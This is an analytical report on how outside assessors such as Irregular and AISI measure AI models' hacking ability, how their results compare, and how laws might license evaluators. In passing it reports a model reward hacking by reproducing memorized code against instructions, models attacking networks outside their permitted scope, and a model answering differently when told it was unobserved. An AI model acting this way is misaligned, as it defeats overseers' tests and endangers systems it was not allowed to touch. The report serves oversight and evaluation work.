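Between the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose from 10% to 15% in about two months, although the model's name stayed the same. The 29 additional challenges may explain part of the rise. Some targets may also have become easier as people published flaws in them, which is why Irregular wants models compared at the same time. OpenAI adds that comparison figures for its older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

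On the same challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 2.5 times as large a share as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a reader who used GPT-5.6 Sol's June score would put the ratio at four. The same-challenge comparison is one of the two best in the table. The other is between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, where the Atomic Challenge averages differ by no more than two percentage points.

Counting the tasks a model "solved at least once" can be misleading when comparing models. On the Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 by this count, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 in June. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on network attacks and vulnerability research, so both tasks it missed must have been about evasion. Yet its average on evasion tasks was one point above GPT-5.6 Sol's in September. Its lower count may reflect fewer runs or a different choice of tasks.

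The early rows are harder to compare. Irregular ran GPT-5.2-Codex in its own harness, but its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex describes using OpenAI's harness, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run. The vulnerability score fell from 80% to 72% and the network score rose from 79% to 86%, and the change of harness could explain either difference. Irregular sensibly called the models "materially similar".

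The zeros on the scenarios may also be due more to the harness than to the models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex suggested that finding the model's upper limit might require other harnesses. Seven months later, Irregular wrote that GPT-5.2 had performed better on the scenarios than GLM-5.2, which solved none. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are different models, but Irregular had earlier described their abilities as similar. It may have retested GPT-5.2 with a better harness and got a better result.

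Irregular's reports on GPT-5.4-Thinking and GPT-5.5 give too little detail to compare scores. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* mentions "some completed CyScenarioBench scenarios", and Irregular reported only that GPT-5.5 solved more of them at a lower cost per success. GPT-5.5 probably solved at least six of the 11 scenarios, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven, including one that GPT-5.5 hadn't.

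The table is good evidence of a large improvement within a year. In December 2025, an OpenAI model solved no scenarios, and by September 2026 another succeeded in 59% of its runs. A better harness or a few replaced scenarios could explain part of that increase, but probably not most of it. The table doesn't reliably show how quickly performance improved from one model to the next.

### GLM-5.3 and answers from memory

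A success can also be real, according to the log, without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. In October 2026, Irregular assessed GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Pogorelec reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result so far for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests. It refused none of the tasks.

In a different kind of task, Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked the model to find them. GLM-5.3 had apparently been trained on many of these programs. It could write out the original code from memory and compare it with the altered version to look for the difference. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them.

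The instructions allowed this, so it wasn't cheating. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. The firm calls this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule that the test depends on.

Memory can have a large effect on a score. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 50 of 100 runs, and memory contributed to 40 of those successes. Without memory, its success rate would be somewhere between 10% and 50%, because it might still have succeeded in some of those 40 runs. In some of Irregular's runs, the remembered code gave the model its first clue, while in others it only confirmed what the model had already found.

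The lower figure is probably the better guide to real attacks. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with a clean version it has memorized, but a natural flaw in a popular program is usually in the original code too. Tests with planted flaws would therefore overstate the danger. Cutting off the internet doesn't help, since the model doesn't need to look up the clean version.

Runs that broke the explicit ban should count as failures, because the model didn't do the task it was given. They should also be counted separately, because a model that ignores a rule about memorised code may also ignore a rule about which network it can attack, as the incidents of the summer showed.

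The cheating doesn't cast much doubt on the three completed scenarios. Irregular builds those networks itself and keeps them private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. But the firm found the cheating only because someone examined how the model got its answers. An automatic check for the right answer would have passed every run in which the model cheated. A buyer should ask what share of the successful runs the assessor reviewed and what it did with those in which the model broke the rules. It would also help to test the model on private code it can't have seen and compare the results.

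### How numbers become a verdict

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, describes how the firm turns test results into a phrase such as "limited" or "meaningful". The firm calculates the model's success rate at each level of difficulty and chooses a cut-off, for example 10%. The model's capability level is the highest difficulty at which its success rate still reaches the cut-off.

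A model's level can depend on the choice of cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol's September results on FrontierCyber were 14%, 15% and 17% on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. Its level is Hard with a 10% cut-off, but it doesn't reach Easy with a 20% cut-off. The method works best when success falls steadily as tasks get harder, and here it rose slightly. The choice matters much less for GPT-6 Astra, which reaches Hard with either cut-off.

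The next step is to work out what an attacker could do with that ability. Irregular treats this as a separate step, in which it identifies the combinations of skills a particular attack requires. A model that can only write deceptive emails is no threat as a fully autonomous intruder, but it may become one if it also learns to move between machines. Test scores can't replace judgment about which attacks matter and how much of each skill they need. Irregular recommends tailoring this judgment to each customer, so two customers could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same runs.

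Irregular hasn't published a rule that links its scores to its verdicts. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that the model, which solved no scenarios, did not materially alter the threat landscape. The firm used nearly the same sentence for Muse Spark 1.1, which solved one. For GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine scenarios and broke 86 real products or configurations, Irregular wrote that offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Few people would dispute either verdict, but a reader can't tell whether three or five solved scenarios would have been enough for Irregular to call the risk "meaningful".

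The reports on GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4-Thinking and GPT-5.5 all contain the same note, word for word, describing OpenAI's "High" rating as conservative. Across these reports, the models went from solving no scenarios to solving several, so the rating should have looked less conservative each time.

A verdict also depends on how hard the tester tried. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI ran the model at its highest reasoning setting and let it use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, the model broke into a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular's statement is presumably accurate for its own tests, but it would have been safer to write "no successful attacks in our setup" than to state a general limit on the model's abilities.

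OpenAI's threshold for a "Critical" rating also leaves room for judgment. A model can meet it by developing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's expert-led tests covered a browser and an operating system, and someone had to decide that these results, together with the rest of the evidence, amounted to "many".

A buyer can't avoid this judgment, but should settle it with the assessor before the first run, because afterwards they would be choosing a cut-off already knowing which verdict it gives. They should write down which results would lead to which verdict, including the number of runs, the cut-off and how to treat rule-breaking. For instance, they might agree that an average success rate above 20% on the scenarios, or one confirmed attack on a fully hardened product, counts as meaningful capability. If the assessor later departs from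 these rules, it should explain why in the report.

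## Checking a reported result from outside

A buyer can settle how results will be judged before the first run and ask for the records afterwards, but outsiders have only what the assessor and the developer publish. That may be a single sentence or, rarely, the full record of a run.

### What each kind of evidence can expose

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What an outsider has | Errors or bias it can expose | What it still hides |
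|---|---|---|
| A summary sentence | A claim that conflicts with other published results | Nearly everything about how the tester got the result |
| A score table | Wrong sums, small samples, a headline taken from the best run | Faulty settings and badly designed tasks |
| A method description | Unequal budgets, missing runs, conclusions that go too far | Whether the tester did what it describes |
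| Sample tasks | Tasks that are easier or less realistic than described | Whether the other tasks resemble the sample |
| Transcripts | Refusals, remembered answers, faulty prompts, attacks outside the range | Runs that the tester left out |
| The tests themselves | Broken graders, shortcuts, impossible tasks | What happened in the original runs |
| A repeat by someone else | Results that depended on luck or on the tester's choices | Faults in the tests that both testers used |

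The order is approximate. For example, an outsider who wants to find out whether a model attacked a real company needs the transcripts more than the tests.

Summaries tend to feature the most striking run. The headline of Constantin's article says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in five hours. That was the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was 15.4 hours. The article gives both figures, but someone who saw only the headline would think the attack usually took five hours, about a third of the median.

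Outsiders can do their own calculations from a table of scores. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) used AISI's data on The Last Ones to estimate the cost of one complete attack by Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in three of ten runs, so an attacker would need three or four runs per success. Bowley estimated that these would cost $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert working for 14 hours, and concluded that the expert was cheaper.

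Two of the inputs are doubtful, though. AISI's April report estimates 20 hours for a human, which at Bowley's hourly rates comes to about $2,500 to $3,800, so the expert's advantage disappears. Bowley's total also implies about $900 per run, whereas AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run with the older Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Mythos Preview may have cost much more per token, but the April report gives no price for it, so Bowley had to guess.

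Knowing how a test was run can change how a reader interprets the score. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial plant, but AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. According to the notes to AISI's chart of The Last Ones, some older models had only five runs at the full budget, while the newest had ten.

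The description of a test sometimes reveals settings that the tester didn't list. Irregular's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't state whether the model had internet access. But the model used a bug fix that was only 55 minutes old, so it must have had either a live connection to the public code or a very recent copy of it.

A score rarely shows why a model failed. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from its results whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

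Transcripts can also expose mistakes by the tester. AISI found the faulty prompt behind part of its July incident by reviewing the runs with automated scans and expert readers. The affected runs would have looked like ordinary successes and failures in a table of scores.

### A checklist for two reports

The checklist below covers nine details a reader needs to interpret a result. It compares Irregular's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol with AISI's December results on Zero Energy, as given in the paper's abstract, AISI's announcement and press coverage. The abstract is only two sentences long, so a detail marked "not in the abstract" may still be in the full paper.

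| Detail | Irregular on GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly stated: the name, but no version or test date | Partly stated: a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested November 10 to 13 |
| Safeguards | Stated: without the cyber safeguards of the released product | Stated: cyber safeguards disabled |
| Harness | Partly stated: the best of several on FrontierCyber, none of them named | Not in the abstract |
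| Number of runs | Absent | Partly stated: 12 for each of the two newer models |
| Budget per run | Absent | Partly stated: median cost and time, but not the limit |
| Task descriptions | Partly stated: an outline of each suite and three findings in general terms | Partly stated: a company network with strong controls and no planted attack path |
| Human comparison | Partly stated: an estimate of several days for one of the flaws | Not in the abstract |
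| Who paid | Absent | Not in the abstract |
| Who approved the text | Absent | Not in the abstract |

Irregular fully states only one of the nine details. The most damaging gap is the number of runs, because the report's main results count tasks solved at least once. Irregular says it worked with OpenAI and thanks the company for its commitment to testing, but doesn't say whether OpenAI paid for the work or approved the report.

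A reader can sometimes fill these gaps from the developer's system card or a government contract notice.

Even a complete checklist would show only that the tester had disclosed something, not that it was true. In its prompts, Anthropic said that the models under test had no internet access, which was false, but the statement would still have earned full marks on the checklist.

Readers can also check whether a report mentions any faults in the test. AISI disclosed a setup error in its Zero Energy tests. Irregular's June report mentions no faults, although the company's test environments had let models onto the internet since at least January. Irregular apparently learned of this only in July. Nothing published shows whether the problem affected the GPT-5.6 Sol scores.

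### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's results on these two ranges are the best public material for checking a commercial assessor. The Last Ones has about 20 hosts in four network segments. Zero Energy's designers hardened it by listing the likely threats and choosing defences against them, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Further detail |
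|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None in 10 runs | Between 11 and 22 of the 32 steps, at about $85 per run |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | Published accounts disagree |
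| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Number of attempts not in AISI's summary |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

The two rows for Claude Mythos Preview show why a report should name the exact version. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the first. The improvement may be real, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, is better evidence of progress.

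The same article reports three successes in ten runs for GPT-5.5, whereas gentic.news had earlier reported two. AISI may have added or repeated a run, or one of the articles may be wrong. The difference is too small to matter for judging the model, but it shows the risk of copying scores from news reports without checking them against the assessor's original text.

#### The missing run and the setup error

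GPT-6 Astra's row covers 11 completed runs because the twelfth never finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes this to an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test. Leaving out such a run is fair because it isn't evidence about the model. But a tester could give the same explanation for dropping a run that was going badly, and readers could tell the difference only from the logs. Here the omission hardly matters, since counting the run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%.

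The setup error is more serious. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the error gave the model more access at the start than the designers had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre's design review wouldn't necessarily have caught this, because someone can still make a mistake when building from a sound design.

How much the error matters depends on what the test was meant to measure. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a hardened network. If the extra access let the models skip the hardest part, the results overstate their ability. AISI could test this by fixing the error and running the models again, or by checking the transcripts to see whether the successful attacks used the extra access.

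The comparison between models is safer to rely on. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed, the two newer models are clearly better at this kind of attack. Its failure is also easier to interpret because the other models' success shows that the network, at least as AISI built it, had a way in.

Zero Energy had no security team watching the network, according to Thesis9. The median attack by GPT-6 Astra lasted almost two days, so a real company's staff would have had some time to notice it. The Last Ones had no defenders either, and AISI concluded in April that it couldn't say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The same caution applies to Zero Energy, even though its controls were stronger.

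GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the lower end of the Wilson interval for its success rate at about 76%. This is strong evidence that it can reliably break into this network under these conditions. But the result covers only one network, and AISI treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its much larger set of short tasks.

### Does GPT-5.6 Sol's failure support Irregular's finding?

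In June, Irregular concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not reliably carry out many kinds of attack from start to finish and had clear limitations against hardened targets and on long tasks. AISI's later results fit this description. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, the weakly defended network, and AISI found that it never solved Zero Energy, the hardened one.

The agreement is modest, partly because "unreliable" is such a broad prediction. Irregular's finding would still have looked right if GPT-5.6 Sol had solved Zero Energy in three of 12 runs, or even six, and only consistent success would have contradicted it. The remark about hardened targets was more specific, so the failure on Zero Energy supports it more strongly.

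The number of attempts matters too. If GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate on Zero Energy is probably below 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it made only three, the rate could be as high as 63%. In its summary, AISI says only that the model did not succeed in any attempt.

In September, Irregular wrote that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But in later tests by AISI, the model took over a hardened network in every completed run.

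Both statements may be correct, because they use "hardened" for different things. Irregular probably meant mainly single products, such as a phone or browser with all its defences switched on. A company network can follow good practice and still have an opening created by how its machines and accounts are connected. AISI's models also had the accidental head start, and Irregular may have stopped its runs long before the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. But a security manager who read only Irregular's statement could have felt safer than AISI's results justify.

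The two testers' scores don't share a common scale either, so nobody can convert a score on one tester's test into an expected score on the other's. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 27% of its runs on Irregular's scenarios and in none on Zero Energy, which suggests that Zero Energy is harder. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its runs on the scenarios and in all of its completed runs on Zero Energy, which suggests the opposite. Different budgets and harnesses could explain the reversal, or one or two scenarios may require a skill that Zero Energy doesn't.

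Results for GLM-5.2 are easier to compare in one respect, because anyone can download it and test a known version. Irregular found that it solved none of the scenarios, and AISI found that it typically stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. The results again agree, but they come from different tasks.

### Why repeating the same test would be stronger

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that GPT-5.6 Sol's reported 28% success rate on the scenarios in June is right, or that a poor harness hid a true rate of 60%. A model with a true rate of 28% might fail Zero Energy completely nine times in ten. Because Zero Energy is hard, a model with a true rate of 60% might also fail it completely six times in ten. A complete failure should then raise the reader's confidence in Irregular's figure only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

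Another tester could instead use its own harness to run the model ten times on each of Irregular's 11 scenarios. The first explanation implies about 31 successes in the 110 runs and the second about 66, so the result would almost certainly show which is correct.

A repeat also helps when the results disagree. If two testers get different scores on the same tasks with the same model, the cause must be luck or a difference in how they ran the test, and they can compare their settings one at a time. If the ranges also differ, the testers can always blame the ranges instead of admitting a mistake.

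Irregular and AISI have also done research together, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions about how to run a model or what a realistic network looks like.

#### When a tester repeats its own test

GPT-5.6 Sol's average on Irregular's scenarios was 28% in June and 27% in September. The September figure may not come from new runs, because Irregular doesn't say whether it ran the scenarios again. The number of scenarios also fell from 11 to 10, and the number that the model had solved fell from seven to six. If Irregular dropped one scenario that the model solved in roughly 40% of its runs, that alone would lower the average from 28% to about 27%.

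The averages on the Atomic Challenges fell by four to six percentage points over the same period. The model hadn't obviously become worse at hacking, so the change probably comes from new runs, a different choice of tasks or an updated version of the model. Since two tests of nominally the same model can differ this much, a gap of two or three points between different models is weak evidence that one is better at hacking.

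AISI's figures also vary slightly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, and gentic.news later gave AISI's figure for the model as 68.6%.

A tester that repeats its own work can measure how much its results vary by chance, but it will usually repeat its mistakes too. Irregular's open internet connection remained in place through months of tests for several developers, and another hundred runs on the same setup would have had the same fault.

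#### Who could repeat these tests

Irregular keeps its scenarios private, so nobody can repeat its tests without its help. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 on its own tasks, so its results are not outside re-tests of Irregular's claims. Repeating the tests with Irregular's own tasks still seems possible, because Anthropic apparently ran CyScenarioBench itself on Claude Opus 5, which suggests that Irregular can let another organisation use its tasks.

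AISI's ranges aren't public either. At the median costs, repeating all 23 completed runs on Zero Energy would cost roughly $6,700 in model usage, which a university department could afford. But the department would also need the range and a version of the models without safeguards, which AISI and OpenAI control. AISI's reports deserve more trust than Irregular's because AISI has no fee to lose and discloses more of its numbers and mistakes, but an outsider would need the same kind of access to confirm a score from either.

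As a compromise, a public institute could invite one qualified outsider to run its range on the institute's servers, where the files would remain. The outsider would choose the harness and publish the result. This would show how much the score depends on AISI's choices, though a shared fault such as a setup error in the range would still affect both testers.

### What direct access has uncovered

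Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Before METR had found anything, the prospect of an inspection led Anthropic to re-examine what its first search had covered. This is the clearest benefit of outside access so far.

Anthropic has described the terms of METR's review:

- METR investigates all four incidents independently.
- It can see transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents happened.
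- It can interview Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information.
- The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

These terms are better than those of most outside assessments. Access to other periods lets METR look for cases that Anthropic didn't identify, and the permission for employees lets them explain a decision without breaking their contracts. The main weakness is that an extension needs Anthropic's agreement, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

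METR had apparently not published its findings by mid-October. Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, so if the eight weeks began then, they ended in early November. METR may have published its findings since, so it's worth checking before relying on Anthropic's account of the incidents.

The review also covers only one side of the events. Anthropic's description of the terms doesn't mention Irregular's own records, which would show who configured the network and what the firm knew about other clients. METR may be able to reconstruct part of this from messages between the two companies.

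METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk gives some idea of what such access involves. METR received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's internal reviewers, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind one of Anthropic's risk ratings. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's conclusions would depend on.

METR couldn't publish the answers at the time, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of them, and METR had to trust Anthropic wherever it couldn't check an answer itself. This is still much better than a system card alone, because Anthropic had to give specific answers to someone who could recognise an implausible one.

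Anyone can also read the transcript of Claude Mythos 5's PyPI attack, which Anthropic released so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can check what the model did and what reasons it gave, but they would need the same version of the model to repeat Anthropic's replays or ask follow-up questions. When Anthropic asked such questions, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

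AISI, too, plans to have METR review its incident, though the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope when AISI published its account. AISI is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour. METR's review would be most useful for assessing AISI's cyber results if it covered the settings and transcripts of ordinary tests as well as the ten runs that went wrong. Otherwise, METR could explain the incident without being able to judge whether AISI's published scores are sound.

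## Laws and standards for outside assessors

METR's reviews of Anthropic and AISI are voluntary, as are nearly all outside tests of AI models. As of early December 2026, a firm needs no licence to test models in the United States or the European Union. The EU expects developers to use outside evaluators, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and Congress is debating who should be allowed to do such work.

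| Rule | Status | Must the developer use an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | In effect for developers that signed it | Yes, with two exemptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but it must disclose how far it did |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No, but it must disclose how far it did |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, for a yearly audit |
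| Executive Order 14409 | Framework finished in August, still unpublished in mid-October | No, and the tester would be the government |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, and the largest developers would need a licensed one |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for powerful models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Code's chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta declined in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

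Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to have independent outsiders test their models, as well as testing them internally. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside test only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect the developer's secrets. Irregular would probably meet these conditions easily. The Code doesn't limit the share of its income that an independent evaluator may earn from one developer.

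The developer has to give assessors enough access, information and time. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, while Irregular usually takes two or three. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, and Irregular has done much of that before it receives the model. Even so, a three-day assessment seems to need a good explanation.

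The Code's most generous terms for assessors apply after a model's release. Signatories should give some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's published contract terms set no such limit. The Code's limit is part of its rules on monitoring released models, so a firm that a developer hires before release can't count on it.

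The conditions for evaluators protect the developer's information but don't cover containment, so a firm could meet them and still leave a test network open to the internet. The Commission's AI Office oversees developers' compliance and, under the Act's timetable, could start enforcing these obligations in August 2026. It doesn't inspect or approve the firms that developers hire.

### California, New York and Illinois

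SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York's amended RAISE Act as following the same template.

Neither state requires the developer to disclose the number of runs, the harness, the assessor's fee or who approved the text. OpenAI's short section on Irregular in the GPT-6 Astra system card would probably meet both states' requirements. A developer that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

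Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

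According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, auditors must have proven competence in frontier model safety, their fees can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would stop OpenAI from owning part of its auditor. The summary doesn't mention investors that own shares in both companies, as Sequoia does with Irregular and two of its clients.

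The law's main limitation is that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, which doesn't necessarily involve testing a model. If a developer's framework promises an outside test of hacking ability before each release, the auditor can find out whether the test took place. Otherwise, the auditor may have nothing to check, and the developer could pass every audit without commissioning a range test.

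Auditors will see more than most assessors do now. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, so officials may have to judge the developer by a version the developer has redacted.

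Massachusetts is considering a stricter rule under which independent evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### What was due on August 1

In July, Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, wrote of an August 1 deadline for American testing standards. The order behind that deadline, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked for two things, neither of them a public document that an assessor could follow.

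The order provides for a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing of models, and it sets no requirements for private assessors.

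The administration met the deadline but wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently didn't stop OpenAI from giving AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

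Commercial assessors can't follow a classified test, and buyers can't use one to judge a supplier. The government may get better measurements from it, because developers can't train models on unpublished tasks. But the results are even harder for outsiders to check than Irregular's.

### Whether Congress should license evaluators

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two committees on July 23 and had not advanced further by early September. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Both the bill and the draft would require developers to use outside evaluators, but they differ on who could serve as evaluators.

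| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate? | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who sets standards for evaluators? | Commerce | Nobody |
| What happens if an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk? | It must refer the matter to Commerce within 72 hours | It must report the risk to Commerce within 72 hours |
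| Who can stop the model? | Commerce, by a temporary order | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI audits? | The act overrides them | The act overrides them |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to have a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The bill defines "very large" as having more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

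An applicant for a licence would submit a plan that lists its tests, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. Commerce would grant the licence only if it found the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. It would revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete or if models the evaluator had verified turned out not to be safe enough. An evaluator could keep its licence in the second case by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it.

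Evaluators would have a reason to be strict if they could lose their licence, and with it their business, for missing a danger. But they might also become too cautious and list every conceivable weakness to protect their licence, which wouldn't help anyone decide which weaknesses matter.

Under the bill, the evaluator must also send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any limits on its access. Developers could then no longer keep an alarming report from the government by refusing to approve it. The published excerpts from OpenAI's contracts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a government, so a legal duty to report imminent risks would be an improvement under either bill.

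Irregular might not get a licence, because it earns its money from developers. It could still work as a subcontractor, since the bill lets licensed evaluators hire specialists, but the same conflict-of-interest rules would apply. Commerce would have to decide how strict to make those rules. If they excluded every firm that has worked for a developer, few organisations with experience testing frontier models would be left.

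#### The case for licences

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that unlicensed auditors will compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This is plausible, because some auditors in Gujarat charged too little to cover proper measurements, and the factories kept hiring them.

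Hashim also objects that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators, even though it overrides state laws on the subject. Only Congress could then raise the standard, which is a serious weakness because a range can go out of date within a year.

Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensing does not have to write one testing method into law. It says evaluators would compete and improve their tests, and the government could remove evaluators whose work failed in practice. This answers the concern about rigid rules, but the government may not learn that an evaluation was bad until a model has done harm.

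#### The case against

Anthropic says its draft bill contains "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is a defense of the whole bill and gives no reason why evaluators should certify themselves. Other people, including some who don't oppose licensing, make better arguments against it.

The value of a licence depends on the office that issues it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the responsible official in a single line among its definitions. The duty to hire a licensed evaluator could also take a long time to begin. If the Commerce Department took its full 180 days to write the rules and licensed the first evaluator the next day, the largest developers would still have another year to hire one. The duty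 would never begin if the department never licensed an evaluator able to take on a client.

It is also unclear what a licence should certify. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that experts still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. An official might approve a method that later proves misleading, and the licence would lead buyers to trust it more.

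Licensing gives the government power over evaluators as well as developers, so an administration that disliked a developer could pressure its evaluator through the evaluator's licence. Hashim describes Anthropic as a target of a capricious executive branch, which may explain why the company's draft leaves so little to officials. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against such pressure. Commerce would have to let the public comment on its rules before adopting them, and Congress's audit office would report every year on the market for evaluators and their independence from the industry.

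The case for licensing is stronger than the case for self-certification, mainly because self-certification would change almost nothing. But a licence wouldn't remove the main conflict of interest, because the developer would still choose its evaluator under the FRONTIER Act. Auditors in Gujarat needed certificates and could lose them, yet 29% of their audits contained false reports. A bill that combined licences with random assignment of evaluators would have stronger evidence to support it.

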